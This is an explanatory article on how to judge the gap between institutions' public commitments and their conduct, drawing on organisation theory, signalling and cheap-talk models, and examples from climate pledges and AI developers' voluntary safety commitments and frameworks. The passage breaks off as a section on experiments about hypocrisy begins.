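# Stated commitments and actual conduct: judging institutions on safety and sustainability

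## What institutions promise, and how their conduct can depart from it

Companies and governments publish commitments on matters of public concern. Most environmental commitments are about greenhouse gas emissions, and those on artificial intelligence (AI) are about testing and controlling models that could cause serious harm. Few of these commitments are legally binding, and those who rely on them, such as investors, customers and other governments, rarely see the work inside the institution. They have to judge a commitment partly by comparing it with the conduct they can observe. *Talk-Action Dynamics*, an article in the journal *Organization Studies*, treats consistency between talk and action as a basic premise for trust.

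In *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, the organisation theorist Nils Brunsson (1986) described a Swedish city that had money for only one of the large public investments its voters wanted. Before an election, the leading politicians ranked 44 possible projects and put a new school first, and during the campaign they said the city would build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians drew up a new list and ranked the school next to last. The budget a month later left the school out, and the following year the city carried out a single project, a new town hall.

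The difference may mean that the politicians lied, that they changed their minds when they saw the accounts, or that they lost a negotiation with colleagues who had wanted the town hall all along. How far a voter should trust the next list depends on which of these happened.

### Values, commitments, policies, practices and outcomes

The word "commitment" often covers five different things. A professed value is a general statement of what an institution cares about, such as safety or clean water. A specific commitment is a promise to do a certain thing or reach a certain result, usually by a set date. A formal policy is the internal rule, budget or procedure that managers intend to use to keep the promise. Daily practice is what staff do. The outcome is the effect on the world that the promise was meant to achieve.

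A hypothetical paint manufacturer with three plants on one river says it cares about the river. It commits to halving its plants' solvent discharge by 2030, and its operating manual requires each shift to pass rinse water through carbon filters. A gap can open at each step from the stated value to the result. The commitment may fall short of the value because it leaves out pigments, which kill more fish than the solvent does. The manual may cover only two of the three plants, so that even full compliance would miss the target. Night crews may open a bypass valve whenever a filter clogs. Or every crew may follow the manual while an old storage tank leaks as much solvent as the filters catch.

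Mismatches can also occur between steps that are further apart. A purchasing rule that always favours the cheapest waste contractor, wherever that contractor dumps, is a policy that conflicts with the professed value. Crews who obey every rule about solvent may still wash pigment sludge down the drain, because no rule mentions it. Sales staff may work against the commitment by pushing the most solvent-heavy paints, without breaking any policy. The discharge may halve while the fish keep dying. A recession that halves production would also halve the discharge, so the company would meet its target even with every bypass valve open. Anyone who judged the company by that result alone would wrongly conclude that it had acted on its promise.

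Two broader terms apply to all five. A stated commitment, or pledge, is an institution's public statement that it will act in a certain way or reach a certain result. An enacted commitment is what the institution does on the same matter, as shown by its decisions, spending, rules and results. Outsiders can usually read the whole stated commitment but see only parts of the enacted one.

### Explanations from organisation theory

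Chris Argyris and Donald Schön began with individuals, arguing in *Theory in Practice* (1974) that people have two theories of action. Someone who is asked how he would behave answers with his "espoused theory", the one "to which he gives allegiance" (quoted in the infed article *Chris Argyris*). His "theory-in-use" governs his behaviour, and an observer has to infer it from what he does.

Argyris (1991), in *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, gave an example from 15 years of research on management consultants. A manager called a team together to review a project that had largely satisfied the client but delivered less than the firm had promised. Argyris thought the team members genuinely believed in continuous improvement. They spent about three hours discussing the manager's mistakes. When he asked about their own, they blamed the client and their managers, and the best suggestion they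 could offer was to "promise less". Argyris concluded that people "consistently act inconsistently, unaware of the contradiction". The evidence has a narrow base, since Argyris and his associates did most of the research themselves. Argyris and Schön extended the idea to whole organisations, in which each member has only a partial picture of how the place works. An official policy can therefore describe the organisation in a way that matches no member's understanding of it.

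Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, looked for the cause outside the organisation. They distinguished its formal structure (its offices, programmes and policies) from its day-to-day work. They argued that organisations adopt many parts of this structure because society regards them as proper, rather than to coordinate the work, as earlier theories had assumed, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves. For example, as safety and pollution became public issues with their own laws and professions, organisations took on programmes to address them.

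Standard rules often fit particular work badly, and different rules conflict. Close inspection would expose these problems, so organisations resort to what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, which means adopting a policy formally while everyday practice goes on without it. Managers delegate to professionals, avoid collecting data on results and keep goals ambiguous. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals define their work as treating patients rather than curing them.

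Their account also implies that decoupling should be common where few people can inspect what an organization produces. A car maker has to keep its structure close to its work because buyers can inspect the car. Schools depend instead on public confidence that they follow the right procedures, since an education is hard to inspect. Protection against a rare disaster seems closer to education, because years without an accident could reflect either good safeguards or good luck. The article illustrates its propositions but does not test them.

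Brunsson argued in the 1986 article, and then in a book, *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), that the problem arises because an organisation's supporters want incompatible things. An organisation has three kinds of output (talk, decisions and products) and can use each to satisfy a different group. In the Swedish city, the school's supporters got talk, other groups got decisions, and those who wanted a town hall got one. Brunsson called this hypocrisy, but he applied the word to the organisation's outputs, not its members' character. Each party group or department can be consistent even when their combined contributions are not.

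Brunsson also suggested that talking in one direction makes it easier to act in the other, and he illustrated this with cases from Sweden. Municipalities under pressure to economise discussed efficiency and then increased both taxes and services. A liberal government carried out the country's most extensive socialisation of industry, and Brunsson's possible explanation was that nobody suspected liberals of wanting it. If he is right, an emphatic statement can sometimes be a sign that the matching action is less likely.

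All three accounts concern a gap between what people say and what they do. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell called this gap policy–practice decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). They argued that it had drawn attention away from a more common and more consequential problem, means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out its policy faithfully but the policy does little for its intended goal. They expected such organisations to grow more complex internally, keep reforming themselves and divert resources from their core goals.

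*Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) reported interviews with the leaders of 200 nonprofit organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area. Of these organisations, 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some of the plans had no real effect on daily work, while others had become routine but were only loosely connected to the organisation's mission. A survey that asked only whether a plan existed would not have distinguished between the two groups.

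Closer monitoring can turn policy-practice decoupling into means-ends decoupling. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022), a review of the research, describes how organisations under scrutiny put more effort into policies they had first adopted for show, but still missed the goals. British police forces, for instance, introduced part-time working and gained only marginally more part-time posts.

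*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) cites a larger case, Nestlé's work on child labour. The company made substantive efforts to monitor and remedy child labour in its supply chain, including local training, but many years later these efforts had not substantially reduced child labour on cocoa farms. The paper then compares four other multinationals, using 81 interviews with managers and 70 documents. The two companies that adapted their practices to local conditions came closer to the intended results than the two that standardised them. Four firms are too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers measured success by what managers and beneficiaries perceived. Still, the finding is awkward for outside evaluators, because the companies with uniform procedures, which are the easiest to check from a distance, had the weaker results.

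### Why a gap need not involve lying

People lie only when they say something they disbelieve at the time. Argyris's consultants believed what they said. A politician in Brunsson's city could have wanted the school throughout and been outvoted. Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupled organisations depend on staff who assume good faith in one another and work hard to make things come out right, and described the resulting confidence as "in no way fraudulent". A company whose filters do not work may have trusted the engineer who chose them.

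Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through*, studied how practice departs from policy in 17 multinational corporations, using 359 interviews inside and outside the firms. Among firms under identical pressures, gaps between policy and practice took different forms and had different causes. Where local units responded without central coordination, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes "emergent", meaning that it grew out of many separate decisions without anyone planning it.

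The ordinary reasons that conduct departs from commitments are easy to find in AI companies, and they can exist even when the chief executive is sincere. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, reviews earlier research on why ethical principles fail to reach daily work. The reasons it reports are that staff have unclear mandates, their performance metrics leave out ethics, and their companies prioritize speed to market.

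An institution's conduct can depart from its promises because of deliberate deception or because of confusion. The gap looks the same either way, so an evaluator can't judge the motive without evidence of what the decision-makers knew and intended when they made the promises.

### Five kinds of gap

Motives are hard to observe, and it is more practical to sort gaps by what happened to the promise.

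| Kind of gap | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not carried out | The institution promises an act and does not perform it. | The Swedish city does not build the school. |
| Carried out on paper | The institution adopts a policy, and daily practice goes on as before. | The paint maker's crews leave the bypass valves open. |
| Carried out without effect | Staff follow the policy, and the result barely moves. | Nestlé monitors child labour, and most of it continues. |
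| Weakened before falling due | The institution changes the date, scope or conditions before the promise comes to a test. | The paint maker moves its deadline from 2030 to 2040. |
| Too vague to check | The wording fits almost any conduct. | The paint maker promises to reduce discharge "where practicable". |

Each kind of departure requires different evidence. To show that an institution did not carry out a promise, an outsider may need only the text of the promise and the date. Showing that a policy exists only on paper requires some information from inside the institution, such as staff accounts, inspectors' findings or internal records. To show that a policy had no effect, someone has to measure the result and estimate what would have happened without it.

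Evaluators can tell that an institution has weakened a promise only if they have the earlier version, because its conduct will match the current text. Some revisions are reasonable responses to new facts, and some make a promise stricter, so evaluators have to read what changed.

Vague promises distort comparisons between institutions. Nobody can show that a company broke a vague promise, so these promises never appear in a count of broken ones. A company that sets a numerical target and narrowly misses it can therefore look worse than a competitor that made only vague promises.

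### Environmental commitments

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own emissions target and submits a new climate plan, known as a nationally determined contribution (NDC), every five years. The treaty's common goal is to hold warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels while pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Article 4 obliges governments to prepare the plans and pursue domestic measures towards them, but not to reach the targets. Some targets also depend on conditions, such as finance from richer countries. A country can therefore fall short in two ways. The ambition gap is the difference between what governments have pledged and what the goal requires, and the implementation gap is the difference between what they have pledged and what their existing policies will deliver.

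A company with a net-zero target promises that by a certain year, often 2050, it will remove as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as it still emits. The target may cover only the company's own sites and the energy it buys, or it may also cover its suppliers and customers' use of its products, which accounts for most of an oil company's or car maker's emissions. Companies also differ in how much they intend to cut their own emissions and how much they intend to offset by paying for reductions elsewhere. Few of the executives who announce a target for 2050 will still be in office when it falls due, and until then a company can miss only its interim targets, if it has set any.

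### AI commitments

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies' promises included having their models red-teamed (attacked by testers looking for dangerous behaviour), protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and publishing more about what their models can and cannot do. Eight more companies joined that September (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

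Parts of the text are hard to check. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies promised to release model weights "only when intended", without explaining how they would decide. The commitments also did not specify how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. On that reading, a company could find a serious danger in testing and release the model anyway without breaking an explicit term.

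The UK government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024. In them, sixteen developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models and to adopt risk management practices throughout development and deployment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). That December, 17 companies in China made their own pledges through an industry alliance.

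Four more companies later joined the Seoul commitments, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI models. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, then listed six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung were harder to classify, because IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six or eight of the twenty signatories had therefore failed to deliver, depending on how an evaluator defines "framework".

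A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, after working on it with METR. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) traces the general form to Holden Karnofsky, who described "if-then commitments", under which a developer must have mitigations Y in place if a model has capability X. People can agree on such commitments even if they disagree about whether the danger is near.

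METR found explicit capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. These clauses are pause commitments, or promises to stop training or releasing models if adequate safeguards are not in place. They are also likely the commitments that developers are most tempted to meet only on paper. The governance researcher Jonas Schuett, whose work the study on China discusses, argued that the high cost of a pause gives developers strong incentives for superficial compliance, and that they therefore need internal auditors.

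All twelve frameworks provide for their own revision. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and dates four of them between February and May 2026. A claim about what the company promised therefore needs a date, though the number of versions does not show whether the promises grew stronger or weaker. Some obligations are no longer voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

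A published framework is an imperfect guide to what a developer does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the twelve frameworks, cautions that a company with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal governance than one with many. It also suggests that some companies outside the small leading group may have written more ambitious provisions than the leaders because they face less pressure to carry them out.

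## What a promise can tell an outsider: the theory

Someone who reads a safety framework or a climate target wants to know whether the institution behind it intends to act on it. Since the 1970s, economists have modelled this kind of problem, in which one party has private information and another must decide how to respond to what the first says or does. The models treat an institution as a single calculating actor, which leaves out the divided councils and muddled multinationals that organisation theorists describe, but they specify exactly when a statement is worth believing.

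### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true, but it can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagined a company, Rayco, that can offer a candidate, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. If it is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and the undemanding one nothing, because it would bore her. If it is low, the undemanding job is worth 1 to her and the demanding one nothing, because it would exhaust her. Rayco also wants her in the job that suits her, so Sally gains nothing by lying and Rayco can believe her.

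This arrangement fails if a low-ability Sally also values the demanding job at 2, as she may if it pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor performance. Sally would then claim high ability whatever her true ability, and Rayco would learn nothing from the claim. Farrell and Rabin call a message "self-signaling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true.

Many public pledges are closer to the altered case. A company that hopes for investment or lighter regulation wants outsiders to think it careful, whether or not it is. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture *Cheap Talk* gives the general result that if the speaker always wants the same response, talk conveys nothing in any equilibrium. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither side could gain by changing its own behaviour.

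More often the two sides' interests partly overlap. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's to a limited degree, for example one who wants to seem somewhat better than the truth. They showed that such a speaker reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. A precise claim would unravel, because listeners would discount it and the speaker would exaggerate more to make up for the discount. With only a few broad claims available, the next one up may be too large an exaggeration to be tempting. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, repaired an error in the proof and confirmed the theorem.)

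In an invented example, a company plans to cut its emissions by between 0 and 100%, and outsiders consider every figure equally likely. The company would like them to expect a cut ten percentage points larger than the one it plans. It can't credibly announce an exact figure, only whether the cut is "modest" (less than 30%) or "large" (30% or more). Outsiders who hear "modest" expect a 15% cut, the middle of that range, and those who hear "large" expect 65%. A company that plans a 20% cut would like them to expect 30%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so it truthfully says "modest". If the company wanted outsiders to expect a cut at least 25 points larger than the one it planned, they would learn nothing from any statement it made.

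A pledge may therefore be vague because the institution cannot credibly say anything more specific, rather than because it is being evasive, but that does not make the pledge easier to check.

Outsiders could also ignore all talk, and institutions would then have no reason to make their statements match the facts. Farrell and Rabin note that this "babbling" outcome is always an equilibrium, but they think it is absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to mislead each other. They expect listeners to start with the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

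Statements about future conduct have to pass a further test. Farrell and Rabin call a message "self-committing" if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. If Susan tells Roberto which restaurant she is going to and he believes her, he goes there, so she wants to go there too. A car maker's announcement of a charging standard works in much the same way, because suppliers who believe it will build for that standard. A promise to pay for pollution filters is not self-committing, because once everyone believes it, the company could save money by leaving the filters out.

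### Costly signals

An act may inform an outsider when talk does not. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot tell which applicants are productive. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others 2, regardless of education. Getting *y* units of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else.

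Suppose the employer sets the level at 1.5 and the extra pay is 1. Reaching the level would cost the less productive workers 1.5, more than the extra pay, so they don't try. It costs the more productive workers 0.75, so they reach it and gain 0.25. The employer finds that the educated workers are more productive and keeps the rule. Any level between 1 and 2 would separate the groups the same way.

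If education cost both groups the same, both would get it or neither would, and the employer would learn nothing. Observers can learn from a costly signal only because an insincere actor would find it too costly to copy. The hypothetical paint manufacturer could spend a million on advertisements saying it cares about the river, but so could a competitor that doesn't. Letting inspectors into all three plants without notice, however, would do the company little harm if the filters were running and a great deal if the night crews had opened the bypass valves.

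Spence also warned that a characteristic can be a signal for one type of job and not for another. Similarly, a company's heavy spending on computer security may reveal nothing about whether it pollutes the local river.

His model covers people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. But large companies and governments make promises repeatedly, and a reputation for keeping them can substitute for a costly signal. An insincere pledge may then make later pledges less useful, if outsiders notice and remember the breach.

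### Updating on a pledge and its aftermath

In both kinds of model, outsiders learn something from a pledge only if sincere and insincere institutions would pledge at different rates. A sincere institution is one that intends to act on its pledge and would give something up to do so. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the difference in rates matters. The numbers below are invented.

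Suppose 50 of 100 institutions are sincere, and 90% of the sincere ones and 60% of the insincere ones pledge. That makes 45 sincere pledges and 30 insincere ones, so an outsider who sees an institution pledge should raise their estimate of the chance that it is sincere from 50% to 60% (45 in 75). If only 10% of the insincere institutions pledge, perhaps because the pledge comes with inspections, there are only 5 insincere pledges and the chance rises to 90% (45 in 50).

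The lack of a pledge is also evidence. In the easy case, where 60% of the insincere institutions pledge, 5 sincere and 20 insincere ones do not, so the chance that a silent institution is sincere falls to 20%. When nearly every institution pledges, the lack of a pledge is stronger evidence than a pledge.

The outsider can then update again after seeing what the institution does. Each row of the table starts from the 60% estimate after an easy pledge.

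| What the outsider observes | Share of sincere institutions that would do it | Share of insincere institutions that would do it | Chance of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institution breaks the promise | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| It keeps the promise when that is costly | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| It keeps the promise when that is free | 95% | 90% | 61% |

In a hypothetical group of 100 institutions that have made a pledge, 60 are sincere and 40 are not. Twelve of the sincere institutions and 28 of the others break the promise, so 30% of those that break it (12 of 40) were sincere. The sincere ones break it for ordinary reasons, such as a failed filter or a lost vote.

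A second breach would lower the chance to about 11%, but only if it were independent of the first. If one recession caused both, the second would add very little evidence. An institution can build a long record of kept promises by promising only what it already planned to do, and the last row shows how little evidence each of those promises provides. An evaluator who counts kept and broken promises without considering how hard each would have been to keep will overrate such institutions.

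Nobody can observe sincerity directly, so in real cases these rates are guesses. The arithmetic is still useful because two people who disagree about a broken promise can use it to check whether their disagreement is about how often a sincere institution would have broken it.

### Promises that lose their appeal

A promise can be sincere when made and still be broken if keeping it is no longer in the maker's interest when it falls due, a problem known as time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that would prefer people not to build houses on a flood plain. If it planned no dams or levees there and people knew this, nobody would live on the plain. But people know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees.

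Patents raise the same difficulty. Governments encourage invention by offering inventors a temporary monopoly. Once an invention exists, society would do better if the government withdrew the patent and let everyone copy the product, but doing so would discourage future inventors.

Kydland and Prescott define a consistent policy as one that is best in each period, taking past decisions as given. Such a policy ignores the effect of later decisions on earlier ones. People choose in the first period partly by predicting what the government will do in the second. By the second period they have already chosen, so the government has no reason to consider how its policy influenced them. Even a policymaker who weighs every future consequence will still go back on the original plan. Stokey (2003) emphasised in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem does not require a conflict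 of interest and appears even in a society of identical households.

Institutions receive the benefit of many pledges before they have to carry them out. If the paint maker wants a permit for a fourth plant, it may promise the town that it will filter the discharge, and its managers may fully intend to. Once the plant opens, the company has its permit and the filters are only an expense. The managers may then change their minds even if nothing about the river or the filters has changed. This is time inconsistency, as distinct from a revision in response to new facts. Because the risk doesn't depend on new facts, outsiders can see it on the day of the promise by asking what the institution will still gain from keeping its word when the expense comes due.

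One remedy is to take away the later choice. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up some of its freedom, because others will then believe its promises. He observed that companies benefit from being open to lawsuits, since few people would otherwise risk lending to them or signing contracts with them. In the flood plain example, a law against building would stop people from building there, which the government's announcement could not do.

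The paint maker could deposit money with the town. If running the filters costs 2 million and the company would forfeit 3 million for leaving them off, it saves money by keeping its word. The deposit is also a costly signal in Spence's sense, since a company that means to run the filters expects its money back and one that means to cheat expects to lose it. The deposit works only if inspectors would catch the cheating and the town would keep the money.

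A promise that its maker can revise alone, such as a frontier safety framework, binds much less. One argument for allowing such revisions is that a binding promise holds even when circumstances give its maker a good reason to break it.

### Promises that are costly to keep alone

The burden of a promise can also depend on what others do. In Farrell and Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of this situation, Susan and Roberto choose between high and low effort in a joint enterprise. Each gets 7 if both choose high effort and 6 if both choose low effort. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each gains 1 by choosing low effort, whatever the other does, so they end up with 6 each, although both would prefer 7.

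Talking does not help them. Susan wants Roberto to believe that she will work hard whether or not she plans to, and even if he believed her, she would have no reason to follow through.

Companies deciding whether to spend money on safety may face payoffs similar to those of companies deciding whether to spend it on cutting emissions. A company that acts alone bears the cost and may lose business to competitors, while much of the harm continues. An institution can therefore sincerely want everyone to act and still be unwilling to act by itself. Anthropic has made this collective action argument about pausing AI development.

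If the argument is sound, a broken promise is weaker evidence of insincerity. Suppose 60% of sincere institutions and 80% of insincere ones would abandon a promise that their rivals had not matched. Breaking the promise then lowers the chance that an institution is sincere from 60% to 53%, rather than to 30%.

An institution usually knows about its rivals when it makes a promise. If the promise includes no condition about them, readers can reasonably take it as a promise to act whatever rivals do, and the institution gets credit for that. If it later cites competition, that may explain why it broke the promise, but not why it left the condition out.

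The payoffs may also be different from those the institution describes. In the stag hunt, which Farrell and Rabin take from the game theorist Robert Aumann, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. Each would hunt stag if sure the other would too, so a believed promise is worth keeping. Aumann objected that even a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits would want the other to believe the promise, because hunting rabbits yields 8 if the other hunts stag and only 7 if both hunt rabbits. Farrell and Rabin grant that this objection has force but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. They add that people who play the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as if it were a coordination problem, cooperating if the other player does.

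A conditional promise can therefore help outsiders tell a real collective action problem from an excuse. An institution that would act if its rivals did can offer to sign an agreement on those terms, and one that refuses cannot blame competition alone. When the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, each can also keep its promise for as long as the others keep theirs. In Farrell and Rabin's account, two firms may sustain a price-fixing arrangement this way. The parties have to be able to see each other's conduct, which is harder when companies keep their safety work or emissions data secret.

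### Talk that runs ahead of practice

Some organisation researchers think outsiders are too quick to treat a gap between an organisation's words and its actions as a fault. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, argue that such gaps can stimulate improvements in corporate social responsibility (CSR), even when organisations do not fully live up to what they say. They call statements about what an organisation hopes to become "aspirational talk".

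Their argument draws on the philosopher John Austin, who pointed out that people do things by speaking, as a priest does when marrying a couple. In *Talk-Action Dynamics*, the same three researchers apply this to a company that announces a sustainability policy. Announcing the policy is already different from merely thinking about it, and the official form suggests a serious intention. The announcement's further effects depend on how others, including the company's own staff, respond to it. For instance, an engineer might cite it in a budget meeting and win money for recycling equipment that managers had previously refused to fund. The researchers concede that treating talk as action can suggest that talk is enough, even though people who demand action on climate change rarely want more talk.

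Some practitioners describe the effect from experience. Lisa Koep interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States and found that public statements prompted action inside organisations and made them more accountable to outsiders, according to Emerald Publishing's *Companies need to be ambitious with their CSR strategies. This is why*. One executive called such statements a "commitment device". The interviewees' work includes making these statements, so they have some reason to think well of them.

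The political theorist Jon Elster made a related argument about insincere speech in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000), which examines the debates that produced the American constitution in 1787 and the French one of 1791. As the research group ArgLab summarises his view, even purely self-interested speakers may have to replace "the language of self-interest" with impartial argument, an effect Elster called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". For example, a delegate from a populous state who wants more seats might argue that burdens and benefits should follow population. When the assembly turns to taxes, his opponents can quote the principle back to him, and he has to accept a larger tax share for his state or appear insincere.

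Both arguments face the objection that talk can take the place of action. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, cite research by Kim and Lyon on American electric utilities that joined a voluntary programme for reporting greenhouse gases. Between 1995 and 2003, these utilities reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, and utilities outside the programme cut theirs. The rules let a company report only its successful projects. The comparison shows that favourable statements can continue for years while conduct gets worse. It does not prove that reporting caused the rise, since growing utilities may have had more reason to join, and the reports concerned finished projects rather than aspirations.

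*Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a conceptual article, tries to explain why the results differ. Managers who persuade themselves with their own CSR rhetoric may at first attract attention and scrutiny from employees. If they keep using it while practice contradicts it, the tension leads people to disengage. The article argues that improvement depends on switching to "agonistic" rhetoric, which makes room for open disagreement.

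Christensen and his colleagues' mechanism and Elster's both need somebody who can hold the speaker to the words. In Brunsson's Swedish city, the politicians promised the school "as soon as possible", so its supporters had no date after which they could complain. A figure and a deadline would have helped them, and so would some power over the next budget.

Outsiders can also watch how the gap between an institution's words and its conduct changes over time. The gap should narrow if talk is leading to action, but if talk has replaced action, the gap will persist or the institution will keep changing its target. Without a time limit, defenders of aspirational talk can excuse any gap by saying that practice has yet to catch up, so their argument is strongest for pledges with interim targets.

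### Silence under scrutiny

Punishing institutions for gaps between their commitments and their conduct can also change what they are willing to disclose. Lyon and Maxwell model this effect, defining greenwash as publicising good environmental news while withholding the bad. For example, Royal Caribbean promoted its advanced wastewater treatment when only 3 of its 26 cruise ships had it, the three that sailed under Alaska's strict rules.

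The firm in their model can withhold facts but cannot lie, because outsiders can verify whatever it reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats such models as a separate family from cheap talk. The firm has two activities. Each is an environmental success or failure, and the managers may not know which when they report. An activist investigates any firm that reports one success and says nothing about the other activity. If the activist finds a hidden failure, the firm is penalized. This threat matters only to managers who know of exactly one success and one failure. They can report both, report only the success, or stay silent.

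Suppose that a success adds 1 to a firm's share price and a failure adds nothing, and that managers have an even chance of learning each result. One firm's activities succeed half the time and another's succeed 80% of the time. At each firm, managers learn that one activity succeeded and the other failed, so the firm's true value is 1. With no penalty, both firms report only the success. Investors cannot tell whether managers know the result of the other activity, and they value the first firm at 1.33 and the second at 1.67.

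If the expected penalty rises to 1, hiding the failure is no longer worthwhile. The weaker firm reports both results and is worth 1, because silence would leave it at 0.67. The stronger firm reports nothing, because investors already expect it to do well and may assume that its managers have no news, so silence is worth 1.27. The higher penalty eliminates greenwash by both firms, but it also stops the stronger firm from reporting its successes.

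With a penalty this high, the dividing line is a success rate of 1/(2 − θ), where θ is the chance that managers know each result. The line is 67% when θ is 50%, and 91% when θ is 90%. At a θ of 90%, the stronger firm would report everything, because investors would suspect a well-informed firm of hiding something. Lyon and Maxwell therefore suggest that governments encourage environmental management systems, which give managers better information about their own plants.

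Real companies seem to face this choice. Activists at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg gave BP a mock award for greenwash, while Exxon, a vocal sceptic of climate change, attracted less of their attention. Lyon and Maxwell also cite interviews by John Peloza in which many CSR managers said they did little or nothing to promote their work because doing so might look self-serving. But scrutiny can also lead companies to say more. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental matters, which fits the model's prediction for firms from which investors already expect bad news.

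The model concerns reported results, and extending it to promises takes an extra step because outsiders cannot verify an intention. Still, a similar incentive applies to a company that sets an internal climate target without publicising it, a practice often called greenhushing. The company avoids the risk of failing publicly, but nobody outside it can hold it to the target.

Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, studied a nationwide panel of police agencies and found that those using community policing more often were more likely to have a formal policy on it, but the link was weaker where they faced competing outside pressures. Desai attributes this to organisations avoiding formal policies on things they already do, to keep expectations low and stay free to stop. An evaluator who read only the policies would underrate an agency that does more than it has formally committed to.

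Silence of this kind changes the Bayesian calculation. Suppose fear of criticism reduces the share of sincere institutions that pledge from 90% to 50%, while 60% of insincere ones still do. Starting from an even chance, a pledge now lowers the probability of sincerity to 45%, and silence raises it to 56%. Critics who punish every shortfall equally could cause this, because careful institutions may stop pledging while careless ones continue.

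### Inconsistency and the value professed

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020), in *Timely Hypocrisy*, observe that inconsistencies of all sorts now attract moral judgement and accusations of hypocrisy, reactions that psychologists have studied in the laboratory. An accusation of hypocrisy is about the speaker, but people sometimes wrongly use it to dismiss what the speaker was defending. If outsiders discover that the paint maker secretly pours solvent into the river, they learn something about the paint maker but have no new reason to think that solvent is harmless or that clean rivers are unimportant.

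The same conclusion follows from Bayes' rule. A broken promise is evidence that solvent is harmless only if the company is more likely to break it when solvent is harmless than when it is harmful. A company that breaks the promise to save money would do so in either case, so the breach doesn't change the probability that solvent is harmless. The reasons for holding the value, such as what solvent does to fish, would be just as good if the company had never mentioned them.

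Conduct can be evidence about more than the speaker's character in two cases. First, when institutions try hard and repeatedly fail, their failure is evidence that the goal is more difficult or expensive than they had said, which may be a reason to revise the target. Second, when the public relies on the speaker for the facts, the speaker's conduct may be evidence about those facts. If an AI developer with unpublished test results warns of a serious danger and keeps building, an observer may suspect that it privately thinks the danger is smaller than it claims. The suspicion may be right, but the developer might equally believe its own warning and expect a less careful rival to take its place if it stopped. The observer would need the test results to tell, and even an insincere developer might be right about the danger.

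## Experiments on how people judge institutions that break their word

A broken promise damages an institution's reputation only if people notice it and think worse of the institution. To test whether people think worse of institutions that break their word, psychologists and political scientists have given participants a short story and asked questions about it. The researchers write several versions that differ in one or two details, such as whether a company made its statement before or after it misbehaved, and assign participants to versions at random. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to those details.

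### Hypocrites and people who admit their failings

Signalling theory suggests that people dislike hypocrites for gaining a reputation they don't deserve, since condemning cheating implies that the speaker does not cheat. But people might also dislike hypocrites for being inconsistent, lacking self-control or knowingly doing wrong. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) reports five online studies that tested these explanations.

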